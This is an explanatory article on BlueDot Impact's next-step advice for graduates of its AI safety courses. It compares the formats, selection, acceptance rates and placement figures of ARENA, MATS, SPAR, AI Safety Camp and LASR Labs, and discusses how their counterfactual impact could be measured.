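# BlueDot Impact's advice to course graduates: ARENA, MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and LASR Labs as next steps

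## What does BlueDot Impact advise its graduates to do next?

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free online courses in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It also teaches AI governance and biosecurity. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its founders set it up in 2022, when 400 people took its first AI safety course. According to BlueDot's *About us*, it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had trained more than 10,000 in total by 2026, when it moved its headquarters to San Francisco. It has raised $71 million and has 20 staff.

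The main course for people with a technical background is Technical AI Safety, which takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others and a facilitator for a two-hour video call. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* lists the topics as alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), evaluations and red-teaming (testing models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses), AI control (using a model safely even if nobody can trust it) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people struggle to check). Applicants need a rough idea of how developers train language models, and BlueDot has a two-hour course for those who lack it.

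Graduates of this course have read about research and discussed it, but the course does not have them do any. That is the gap which follow-on programmes fill: structured training or research programmes that people take after an introductory course. Five established ones are:

- ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a full-time bootcamp in London that teaches the machine-learning engineering behind safety research.
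- MATS, which yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, spells out as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a full-time research programme in Berkeley and London.
- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which matches people with research projects that they do part-time and remotely.
- AI Safety Camp, whose 2026 edition Groundless Alignment, a group leading three of its projects, describes as a three-month online research programme.
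- LASR Labs, short for London AI Safety Research Labs, where small teams work full-time on a research paper.

ARENA teaches a syllabus. The other four are research fellowships, in which participants carry out a project supervised by a mentor, who is an experienced researcher. In *Programs Directory*, a personal shortlist, vivekstills (2026) warns that dates and stipends change every cycle and tells readers to trust only the official pages.

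### The programmes BlueDot names

BlueDot's fullest public list of next steps, on its Technical AI Safety course page, has eight programmes: MATS, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, LASR, ERA, Pivotal, ARENA and SPAR. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra, and the AI company Anthropic runs Anthropic Fellows. ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge, and Pivotal is one in London. BlueDot calls all eight competitive, says its graduates have gone on to each of them, and offers to help graduates decide which to try. Its staff also look for promising participants during the course and introduce them to the people who run fellowships.

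The list has no order or criteria, so a graduate can't tell from it where to start. BlueDot leaves that to individual advice, while other guides publish an order. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts short exercises such as hackathons first, then part-time online fellowships like SPAR, and treats MATS as a harder step.

*Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, an undated BlueDot blog post for graduates of the course, has a shorter list. It names ARENA, MATS, Pivotal, LASR and PIBBSS (spelled "PIBBS" there), a fellowship that brings in researchers from other sciences. BlueDot says that most AI safety organisations care more about what people have done than about their credentials, and gives this as the reason so many fellowships exist. It mentions the programmes only briefly while making this point, and doesn't advise graduates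 to join any particular one.

ARENA, MATS, LASR and Pivotal are on both lists, while SPAR is only on the course page. AI Safety Camp is on neither list, and BlueDot does not mention it on its pages about its project course, in-person programmes or grants. The camp's part-time, remote format cannot fully explain the omission, because SPAR is also part-time and remote.

BlueDot may well recommend more to people who log in. The last unit of the course, "Start contributing", has two pages of next steps. Visitors without an account see only two titles on the technical fellowships page, BlueDot's *Next steps*: the Anthropic Fellows Programme and BlueDot's own Project Sprint. On BlueDot's *Next steps* page on programmes, they see a line of introduction and no names. AI Safety Camp is not on the public lists, but BlueDot could recommend it behind the login.

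BlueDot also has working ties with some of the programmes it names. BlueDot's *Inside Pivotal* advertised a joint session with Pivotal on what strong fellowship applicants look like. Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, is a mentor at MATS. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, he takes fellows who want to found a safety company or start an ambitious project to bring people into the field. These ties probably make BlueDot better informed about Pivotal and MATS than about the other programmes, and may also make it more likely to mention them.

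### Apply first, or do a project first

BlueDot is much more specific about when to apply than about where. Its advice depends on what a graduate can already show, especially whether they have a portfolio project, which is a finished and published piece of research or engineering that lets employers and programmes see what they can do.

BlueDot advises anyone who already has a strong portfolio or strong technical skills to apply at once and do a project later if needed. The hiring managers, researchers and engineers it spoke to said that people often underestimate their own experience or overestimate how much a role requires. They also said that nobody is penalised for reapplying, and BlueDot adds that a second application can count in a candidate's favour if it makes clear what has changed since the first. The post doesn't define a "strong" portfolio, but if applicants tend to underrate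 themselves and a rejection does no lasting harm, someone in doubt should lean towards applying. These remarks were about jobs. They plausibly apply to fellowships too, but the managers BlueDot quotes do not choose fellows.

A project makes the most sense for people who can code and whose job applications keep failing. It also suits people who are undecided, since a small project lets them find out what the work is like without much commitment, and people early in building their skills, who will learn faster from a real task than from general study. Being able to code here only means being able to read and review code, fix errors, and write basic functions and loops. People who can't yet do this should learn it first.

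BlueDot advises graduates against doing a project if they would do it because they think technical research is the only way to contribute. In its view, someone several years into another career has expertise that others are spending months trying to acquire, and would do better to use it. It recommends that these graduates look at the career review of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and at BlueDot's own AGI Strategy course, which also covers non-technical routes.

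BlueDot has a separate, blunter guide for experienced software engineers. It tells them to start applying now and to write to organisations that have not advertised a post. Research teams need people who can take an experiment that works on a thousand examples and run it on millions, or find out why a batch of evaluations fails overnight. This work takes ordinary engineering skill and only a basic grasp of machine learning, though leading a research direction or inventing new training methods takes far more. For engineers who want to build up their machine learning, the guide suggests working through ARENA's material on their own, which is free and requires no admission. The guide's writer admits to being an outsider to both engineering and safety research and thanks seven people for their feedback, so the advice should be weighed as a digest of what practitioners said.

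BlueDot's main argument for doing a project comes from hiring managers in government, non-profits and the leading AI companies, who all told it that an excellent project is one of the strongest signals a candidate can send. BlueDot's companion guide adds that several managers had made offers to candidates, or moved them forward faster, because of such a project. The managers' views matter because they make the hiring decisions, but BlueDot does not name them or say how many there were. Managers also remember an excellent project that won someone an offer more readily than the many decent ones that did not, and a graduate planning a week's work would want to know how many decent projects failed to win an offer.

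A week is what BlueDot has in mind. The companion guide asks for 20 to 40 hours and suggests three kinds of project:

- fixing two to five open problems in a software tool that safety researchers use;
- reproducing one published finding and adding a small change;
- getting the code of a published paper to run properly, so that the next person can build on it.

BlueDot advises spending at least one full day writing up the result, because people who skimp on this find that nobody reads their work. It acknowledges that fellowships offer more structure, a mentor and a stipend, but says a person can do a project without a fellowship.

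The guide tells readers not to worry about making a novel contribution, because good research judgement takes months to develop. A fellowship provides months of supervised work. A reader raises a more practical difficulty in a comment under the post. A beginner has to read and understand several papers to find one that can be reproduced but still leaves something to do, and that alone could take up much of the week.

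### From further courses to a problem of one's own

BlueDot's advice was quite different two years ago. In November 2024 Li-Lian Ang, who writes much of it, published *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course* (2024) for graduates of a beginners' course. Ang offered them two tracks, alignment and governance, and the next step on either was another BlueDot course. Graduates who did not want to wait for a start date could study the curriculum alone, form a group on BlueDot's Slack workspace or run their own version of the course. Ang named many employers where graduates had gone to work, but no outside fellowship that might help a reader get a job there.

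The 2024 post's advice differs from today's partly because it was for people who had just finished an introduction, whereas the newer posts are for people with 30 hours of technical material behind them. BlueDot also directed graduates to outside opportunities in earlier years. An older careers guide, *Working in technical AI Safety*, was published under AI Safety Fundamentals, the name BlueDot then used for its courses. It came with a board of these opportunities and encouraged people to apply whether or not they had taken the course.

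In 2025 BlueDot redesigned its courses after the release of OpenAI's o3 model convinced its staff that AI was advancing faster than the courses assumed. It interviewed more than 50 experts about what to teach instead. Around the same time it began to look for founders, and launched the AGI Strategy course alongside a $1 million fund. BlueDot reported that within two months the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. It later described the AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety courses as "feeders" for the second version of its Incubator Week, a five-day trial for would-be founders. By then the same 30-hour course could lead to either a research fellowship or a new organisation.

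The latest statement is another post by Ang, "Don't just get a job, solve the problem", published on 11 November 2026 and listed first in BlueDot's blog archive. BlueDot gives newcomers similar advice in *About this blog*, saying they should start with a problem they hope to solve, not with a list of vacancies. Elsewhere, it adds that people should then choose a problem and get started. Other recent titles make similar points. One from September 2026 is subtitled "The most important problems still need owners", and one from late October urges people who excel at technical work to go into finding and developing talent.

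The new advice changes how a graduate might use a list of eight fellowships. Someone following the earlier posts asks which programme would most strengthen their portfolio, while someone who starts from a problem will first want to know who works on it, and may find that only one or two programmes, or none, have a suitable mentor. The new advice does not contradict the earlier posts, which remain online, and the course still sets two of them as reading, according to BlueDot's *Choose your focus*.

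### BlueDot's own next steps

BlueDot now offers many next steps itself. It runs the Project Sprint and Incubator Week, makes four kinds of grant, and has announced a residential fellowship for early 2027. Media Grants go to journalists, writers and creators, and Seed Grants go to new projects and organisations. Rapid Grants and Career Transition Grants are the most relevant to graduates trying to enter the field. The terms below are from its website in late 2026.

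| Offer | Form | Meant for | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sprint | 25 hours online, with a weekly one-hour check-in | People who can code and want a published project | Free |
| Rapid Grants | Decision in about 5 days | People taking a promising next step | Up to $20,000 |
| Career Transition Grants | Funding and advice for a period of full-time work | People already on their way into the field | $20,000 to $200,000 |
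| Incubator Week | 5 days in San Francisco | Pairs who might found an organisation together | Expenses paid; up to $200,000 in grants |
| Deep Field Fellowship | 8 weeks full-time in San Francisco, 1 February to 26 March 2027 | People committed to full-time work who lack an overview of the field | Flights, housing and food |

The Project Sprint is the closest of these to the one-week project that the blog posts recommend, but participants work alongside about eight peers, and an expert helps them choose a manageable question and comments on their work. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* gives priority to graduates of the Technical AI Safety course. Past participants have reproduced findings by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and repaired TransformerLens, a tool for looking inside models. The expert does not teach coding, but people who are not comfortable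 with it can write an essay instead.

Rapid Grants have changed the most. At first BlueDot gave Sprint participants $50 to $100 for an initial experiment and up to $500 once it showed promise, and it refused to pay for their time. BlueDot later raised the limit to $10,000, and it is now $20,000. *Rapid Grants* lists time and living costs among the expenses BlueDot will fund. In principle, this makes independent work more realistic for a graduate whom every fellowship has turned down. But the 1,362 grants made so far total $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each, which would not cover living costs in London or Berkeley for long.

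Career Transition Grants are far larger and far fewer. BlueDot has made 84 so far, worth $5.3 million in total, or about $63,000 each. The grants developed from BlueDot's plan *The Bridge*, which was for people with a strong record who were ready to leave their current career. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, applicants must show evidence of recent action, such as research, writing or technical work, and recipients cannot hold a job alongside the grant. They also send weekly updates and have regular check-ins with staff. BlueDot will generally not pay for a master's degree or a PhD, which it considers an indirect route for most people. BlueDot's *Grants* states that applicants need not have taken one of its courses, though participants and alumni have a better chance of getting the smaller Rapid Grants.

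The two residential programmes suit people with different levels of experience. BlueDot's *Incubator Week* is for those who already work in or near the field, have a possible co-founder and would leave their current work if the week went well. The 50 participants in its past cohorts have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. BlueDot's *Programs* describes the Deep Field Fellowship as years of context in eight weeks, for people who have decided to work on AI full-time but are new to the field or know only one part of it. Many people who have just finished a 30-hour course fit that description, so BlueDot will now compete for some of the same graduates as the fellowships on its own list.

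## How do the five programmes differ in format and selection?

ARENA participants all do much the same exercises, so applicants only have to get in. At the four research fellowships (SPAR, AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs and MATS), applicants also have to get onto a suitable project, and each programme handles this differently.

The table lists the terms of one recent or upcoming round of each programme. Most come from the programmes' own pages, such as SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* and MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

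| Programme and round | Length and place | Hours a week | Money | Who chooses participants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 9.0, 5 October to 6 November 2026 | 4–5 weeks, London | Full-time | No stipend; travel, housing and food paid | Staff | Not stated |
| SPAR, 16 February to 16 May 2026 | 3 months, remote | 5–20 | Unpaid | The project's mentor | 13% to 33% in autumn 2025, depending on how many projects a person applied for |
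| AI Safety Camp 11, January to April 2026 | 3 months, remote | Part-time | Some stipends for people on low incomes | The project lead | Not stated; 405 applications for 32 projects in the 10th edition |
| LASR Labs, 11 January to 9 April 2027 | 13 weeks, London | Full-time | £15,000, plus food and flights | Staff | Not stated |
| MATS, 19 January to 10 April 2027 | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | 40 | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | Staff first, then mentors | Not stated |

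### Learning the engineering at ARENA

ARENA runs at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office it shares with LASR Labs, Pivotal and BlueDot itself. On most days early in the course, participants work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. After that, participants spend a week on each of these:

- building a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and studying what happens inside it;
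- training models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards;
- writing a test for language models, running it, and building AI agents;
- doing a small research project, often reproducing a published paper and perhaps extending it.

ARENA's final project is about the size of the one BlueDot advises graduates to do on their own, but participants start it after several weeks of practice.

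ARENA applicants must write Python well and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. For ARENA 9.0, they filled in a form expected to take up to 90 minutes, then took a coding test and had an online interview. ARENA also asked how they might contribute to technical AI safety and how the course would help. It planned to accept around 30 people and sent them about eight hours of preparatory work. People who aren't accepted can study the free materials alone and join a Slack group for others doing the same, so they mainly miss the teaching and the company of other participants.

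### Part-time projects at SPAR and AI Safety Camp

SPAR and AI Safety Camp both let people keep a job or continue a degree. At SPAR, professionals offer projects to mentor, and applicants choose which ones to apply for. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, offered one on detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Janika Schmitt of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio offered another on finding regulatory parallels to the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. SPAR participants present their results at an online Demo Day, which researchers from METR, MATS and other organisations attend.

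SPAR takes everyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, and many have never done research. Individual mentors can be much more particular, and may want, for example, a lawyer or somebody who knows PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Applicants answer some general questions and usually a further set for each project. Mentors may then interview them, and the mentors, not SPAR's staff, choose whom to accept. SPAR told applicants for spring 2026 to apply early because mentors were reading applications as they arrived. It also suggests that technical applicants strengthen their applications by completing ARENA's curriculum and reproducing a paper.

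AI Safety Camp's projects are proposed by the people who will lead them. A project lead needs an idea and some research experience. The organisers help turn the idea into a plan, and the lead then reads the applications and picks a team. Supervision probably varies more at the camp than at SPAR, because SPAR's mentors already work in the field, while a camp lead may be only slightly more experienced than the team.

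AI Safety Camp also accepts a wider range of work. Its eleventh edition included a project to start a YouTube channel of short videos, and the camp has reported that the number of projects about stopping or pausing AI doubled to ten. The camp depends on private donors. Its organisers warned before the eleventh edition that they could not continue without donations, but they have since raised enough to plan another edition. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, lists 29 November 2026 as the deadline for joining a team.

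### Full-time research at LASR Labs and MATS

LASR Labs admits people before they know what they will work on. In the first week, participants study and criticise a handful of projects and say which they prefer, then staff sort them into teams of three or four. Each team has a supervisor, in past rounds often from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute or the safety lab Apollo Research. The team spends the other 12 weeks writing and submitting a paper. LASR starts this way because it wants participants to practise choosing projects, since two done equally well can differ enormously in how much they matter. The drawback is that someone with a firm research interest can't be sure any of the projects will fit it.

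LASR looks for machine-learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills but has no fixed experience requirements. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. Selection starts with an application form, followed by a skills assessment and an interview. The pay has risen quickly. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for its summer 2026 round, which was also 13 weeks long.

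Applicants to MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) say in advance whom they want to work with. Mentors lead "streams", each with its own research agenda, which are grouped into seven tracks ranging from empirical research to biosecurity and founding organisations. Each fellow in a stream has their own project, and mentors differ in how much they leave open. BlueDot's chief executive, for example, designs the project with the fellow and expects them to spend the first week or two working out what to do.

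MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps when they get stuck. Those in technical streams get up to $16,000 a month for computing, more than twice their stipend. After the 12-week fellowship, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of paid research, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted.

Selection for the winter 2027 round took from August to November. MATS describes three stages:

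1. Applicants give their background and the names of two referees, write two answers of roughly 200 to 600 words, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Some tracks add questions.
2. Applicants to the Empirical track take one or two tests of research judgement and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours. Those who pass choose their streams and answer questions for each. Applicants to other tracks go straight to choosing streams.
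3. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they would like. Applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

MATS does not require experience in AI safety, and it welcomes technical researchers who are new to machine learning if they reason well and show research potential. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a form or test explicitly allows it. Earlier rejections don't count against applicants, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

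MATS is normally full-time, but it may let an exceptionally strong candidate with other major commitments work 20 hours a week for proportionally less pay. Some mentors will supervise remotely. People who need a J1 visa to enter the United States can work part-time only if they take part remotely or from the UK.

### Why one acceptance rate misleads

According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied for one or two projects in autumn 2025 got onto one, compared with 20% of those who applied for three to five and 33% of those who applied for six to ten. The differences between projects were far larger. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. If both had taken two people, the first would have accepted under 1% of its applicants and the second 40%.

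SPAR concludes that people should apply for as many projects as they have time for. This is sensible advice, but the figures probably overstate how much it helps, because people who apply for eight projects may be keener or better qualified than people who apply for one. Each of their applications also seems to have been less likely to succeed. If the people who applied for the most projects had been as successful with each application as those who applied for one or two, about half of them would have got in, but only a third did. They may have put less work into each application or applied for projects that suited them less well.

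An overall acceptance rate for MATS would have the same weakness, since it would combine seven tracks and many mentors who want different things. It would be more informative for ARENA and LASR Labs, where applicants compete for a common pool of places, but neither gives one in its latest call. AI Safety Camp received about 13 applications per project for its tenth edition. With four places on each team, around a third of applicants would have got in.

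For the programmes as a group, cleverhack repeats rougher estimates of acceptance rates from a May 2026 roadmap on the forum LessWrong: 3–10% at selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% at part-time remote ones. The second figure fits SPAR's own numbers. Both are useful for deciding how many applications to send, but they are a poor guide to an applicant's chances with a particular mentor.

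Applicants need to know what mentors are looking for. Pranjal Garg, who had been applying for AI safety posts for some months, mostly without success, tried to map this across programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, labelled each with its research themes, and analysed the themes to see which ones the field was prioritising for new researchers.

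This method measures what mentors offer, which can differ considerably from what participants end up doing. A project with one place counts the same as a project with five unless the analyst weights them. Longer lists also count for more in a simple total, and SPAR's spring 2026 list was more than four times as long as the one for AI Safety Camp's tenth edition. A common theme isn't necessarily easy to get into, because its share of applicants may be even larger than its share of projects.

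### What selection took for one applicant

One applicant kept a public log of applications to seven programmes, including SPAR, MATS and LASR Labs, for rounds between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. The applications took about 60 hours. MATS took 22 hours, with four spent on the general application, 13 on questions from particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. SPAR took nine hours, for five projects and two interviews. LASR took four hours, not counting a final interview that the applicant turned down.

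The results were hard to predict. The applicant got full marks in MATS's coding test and received a work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to, but got no offer. According to the log, some people got into MATS with much lower scores, and most of those with full marks did not. SPAR at first rejected the applicant from every project. The two mentors who had interviewed them were surprised and got in touch, and the organisers then gave the applicant a place. LASR's assessment had ten multiple-choice questions on the basics of machine learning and three coding tasks. The applicant guessed many of the answers but still reached the last round, by which time they had accepted an offer from Astra.

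The candidate was strong, with a first-author paper and an internship testing AI systems for weaknesses. Someone whose only experience is BlueDot's 30-hour course would probably get fewer offers for the same effort. According to the log, the acceptance rate was around 18% for SPAR's autumn 2025 round and, from hearsay, 8% for MATS.

Later applications took less work than the first because the applicant reused answers from the MATS form elsewhere, and Astra accepted the same references and coding score. MATS has since changed the order of its application steps. In the log, stream questions came before the coding test, but Empirical applicants for winter 2027 had to pass the tests first. Those who failed did not have to answer the stream questions, which were the most time-consuming part.

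### Three graduates

Suppose three people finish BlueDot's technical course in December 2026.

The first is a software engineer who can't leave a full-time job. That rules out LASR Labs and, in practice, MATS, whose reduced schedule is still 20 hours a week. SPAR fits best because some of its projects need only five hours a week. AI Safety Camp would also fit, but the deadline for its next edition has just passed. ARENA is possible only if the employer allows four weeks' leave and the engineer can skip the optional first week. Otherwise, the engineer can work through ARENA's materials in the evenings, which would also help with an application to SPAR.

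The second is a student who is free from June to August 2027. MATS's summer round runs from 1 June to 20 August and applications open on 17 December, so the student has to start almost at once. LASR is taking expressions of interest for its next round, which runs from June to September, according to cleverhack. The student should check the exact dates, because LASR's summer 2026 round ran until 16 October, well into most university terms. A student with little machine-learning experience is more likely to meet MATS's criteria than LASR's. ARENA has not set dates for a summer round, but it also takes expressions of interest.

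The third is a physicist with several publications who can move to London or Berkeley. All five programmes are open to this person, and BlueDot's advice that people with a strong portfolio should apply at once fits. The choice among the programmes depends largely on whether the physicist already has a research question. A physicist who has one can look for a MATS stream that fits it, or propose it to AI Safety Camp and lead the team. Otherwise, LASR may be more useful, because participants compare possible questions as part of the programme. ARENA makes sense if the physicist has never trained a neural network and wants to learn how before joining a project.

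## What do participants go on to do, and how much is due to the programme?

All three of these graduates would want to know how likely a programme is to lead to a job. The usual measure is a placement rate, the share of former participants who later work in AI safety, but each organisation defines it differently. The table gives the main published figures. SPAR is missing because it promotes its papers instead of a placement rate.

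| Organisation | Whom the figure covers | When | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | Alumni of earlier rounds, number not given | Early 2026 | Work in AI safety or security | 90% |
| MATS, alumni survey | 72 alumni of the first four rounds, a 46% response | Early to mid-2024 | A job, internship or independent research in alignment | 78% |
| MATS, announcement | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 2026 | Direct work in AI safety or security | 80% |
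| ARENA 7.0 | All 29 participants | Last day, February 2026 | Being in a hiring process for a technical safety role | 4 people |
| AI Safety Camp | 24 participants from all camps, about a 10% response | Published January 2024 | Work or side projects in AI safety | 17 people (71%) |
| BlueDot | Graduates of its courses, number not given | Within six months | "Impactful roles" | 25% |

### What the programmes have published

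LASR Labs gave its 90% figure in an advertisement for its summer 2026 round, without saying how many alumni it counted or how it traced them. The employers it named include Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, so the figure seems to include grantmaking jobs as well as research. LASR also reports that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 round. LASR rounds have had about 12 to 16 people in teams of three or four, so half may mean only two papers. But outside reviewers approved those papers, so the acceptance rate is better evidence of quality than a simple count of papers.

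MATS published much more detail about its 2024 survey, which covered people who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The 49% is more relevant to a graduate who wants a salaried post, since an independent researcher may be living on a short grant. The share of all participants working in alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing so, to about 90%, if all of them were. Of those who replied, 68% had also published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong.

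MATS has published two versions of its newer figure. When it advertised its summer 2026 round, it wrote that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In its autumn announcement, MATS gave the same percentage only for people who had finished before 2025, and added that 10% of them had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. The second version is safer to use because more recent fellows may still be on a MATS extension or looking for work.

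ARENA surveyed people on the last day of its seventh round. Four were in a hiring process for a technical safety role, and one of them said this came directly through ARENA. Nearly everyone else was applying for such roles or planned to. Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the course, and the averages rose from 3.7 to 7.0 for mechanistic interpretability and from 4.5 to 7.9 for evaluations. These answers suggest that people left ARENA confident and keen to work in the field, but the survey was too early to show how many would get jobs.

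According to SPAR, most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints with participants as co-authors. Preprints don't have to pass peer review, so this is weaker evidence of quality than LASR's conference figure.

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the five programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* surveyed past participants but received only 24 replies, so it also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing related to AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, not counting their camp projects.

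### What counts as an impactful role?

BlueDot Impact says on its website that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It does not define the term or say how many graduates it followed. A research job at an AI safety organisation presumably counts, but a fellowship, a three-month grant to work alone or a government job that occasionally involves AI might count too. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, so some of the roles may have little to do with AI.

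The 25% figure probably uses a broad definition or covers only some graduates. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. BlueDot says only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, and Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, estimates that the AI safety field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. If the 25% applied to all alumni and counted only full-time AI safety jobs, BlueDot's graduates would make up most of the field. The figure therefore isn't good evidence that a graduate has a one-in-four chance of an AI safety job.

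### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The programmes admit different people, so LASR's 90% does not show that LASR is better than MATS at getting people jobs, or that both are better than BlueDot. BlueDot teaches thousands of people, many of them new to the subject. LASR admits a small group and advertises to people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year. ARENA chooses participants partly by how likely they are to go into AI safety instead of general AI development, so a high placement rate would partly reflect its admissions policy.

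The programmes also survey participants at different times, which can affect the results. ARENA surveyed its participants before they went home, while some of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 had finished two years earlier. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey, between 70% and 100% of respondents from the fourth and fifth rounds had published something since MATS, compared with 33% to 40% from the eighth. The eighth round had had much less time to publish. The groups had between 4 and 20 people, so the exact percentages mean little.

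People who have done well are probably more willing to answer a survey about their careers, so the same analysis describes its results as an upper bound. Its figures are also inconsistent. The table shows 83% to 100% of respondents in each round working at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. LASR may have avoided the problem of missing replies by looking people up, but has not said whether it did.

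Several programmes could also count the same person as a success, such as someone who takes ARENA, then SPAR, then MATS and finds a job. A researcher who examined 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, found that about a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

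Organisations can also appear in more than one programme's results. MATS lists Apollo Research among the start-ups its fellows co-founded, and an alumnus said in its survey that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Arb Research's respondents also named Apollo as a project that grew out of contacts made at AI Safety Camp. Both accounts may be true, since a founder can need help from more than one programme, but adding the two programmes' results together would count Apollo twice.

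### Who would have got there anyway?

Applicants cannot tell how much a programme helps from its placement rate, even a perfect one. Part of any good result is a selection effect, because the programme admits people who would have done well without it. The rest is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants achieved and what they would have achieved otherwise.

Suppose a programme has 100 participants, and 80 of them find work in AI safety. The programme could truthfully advertise that 80% of its participants found such work. But if 60 of the 100 would have found it anyway, the programme accounts for only 20 of those 80 percentage points.

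A programme can also get people into the field sooner, even if they would have entered it anyway. If the other 60 people in the example each started work six months earlier, together they would do 30 extra years of work. Kidd has defended MATS on these grounds, arguing that researchers take a long time to train and need experienced mentors, who are scarce. On this view, MATS should be judged mainly by how much time it saves, which a placement rate doesn't measure.

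In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a weak claim. Another 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. ARENA participants guessed that learning the four-week course alone would have taken them over nine weeks. People can't observe what they would have done otherwise, and those who have just enjoyed a programme may well overstate its effect.

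MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. This does not show how much difference the programme made to them. People this committed might well have found another way into the field, but they may also have been willing to come unpaid because they expected MATS to help them a great deal.

Two organisations have gone beyond asking participants for their opinion. Arb Research took the 21 AI Safety Camp participants who had begun publishing and removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, about 8% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The estimate is a judgement based on career histories, and Arb was not entirely independent, because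 one of its co-founders had attended the camp and credited it with his move into the field. But it is a much more modest claim than the 71% in the survey.

BlueDot compared what 342 alumni had planned in January 2022 with what they did later, and found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen had already been doing so before the course. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had wanted to enter the field beforehand and 20 had shown no interest in it. BlueDot believed most of these 20 would not have been in AI safety without the course. The 20 make up about 6% of the 342 alumni, which is close to Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp. But BlueDot argued that it had also helped many of the 85 find good roles sooner.

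### How to measure the difference

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one. If a programme scores its applicants and admits everyone above a certain mark, people just above and just below it should be similar. The programme could check 18 months later how many in each group work in AI safety. A jump at the mark would be good evidence that the programme made a difference. Researchers have used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study early-career science grants and a start-up accelerator.

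A single round is probably too small. Suppose that 80% of 30 admitted applicants and 60% of 30 near misses found work. The 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so it could be due to chance. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take about 150 people in each group. ARENA would need five rounds to reach that number, or several programmes could pool their results.

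The method also suits MATS and SPAR less well, because mentors choose the participants and there is no single pass mark. But MATS could still track the people on its waiting list, which had about 63 people in summer 2026 according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). The same analysis found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the round. If applications predict performance this poorly, there may be little difference between the last person admitted and the first person on the waiting list. The analysis could not test this directly, because mentors only rated people who got in.

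Many applicants who narrowly miss a place will join another programme, like the one whom MATS turned down and Astra accepted. The comparison would therefore measure how much better MATS is than the next best option, rather than than no programme at all. That is more useful to someone choosing between offers, but it would give little evidence about the strongest participants, who were never near the cutoff. Some organisers think a few exceptional people account for most of a programme's value. Others reply that these people were the most likely to succeed without it.

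A lottery among similarly qualified applicants would be even more convincing. MATS has resisted the idea because its mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and because its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. It could still follow up people it has already rejected.

An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026, including all five here, found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail several times but has not released the results. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, published its own assessment in response to the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next round.

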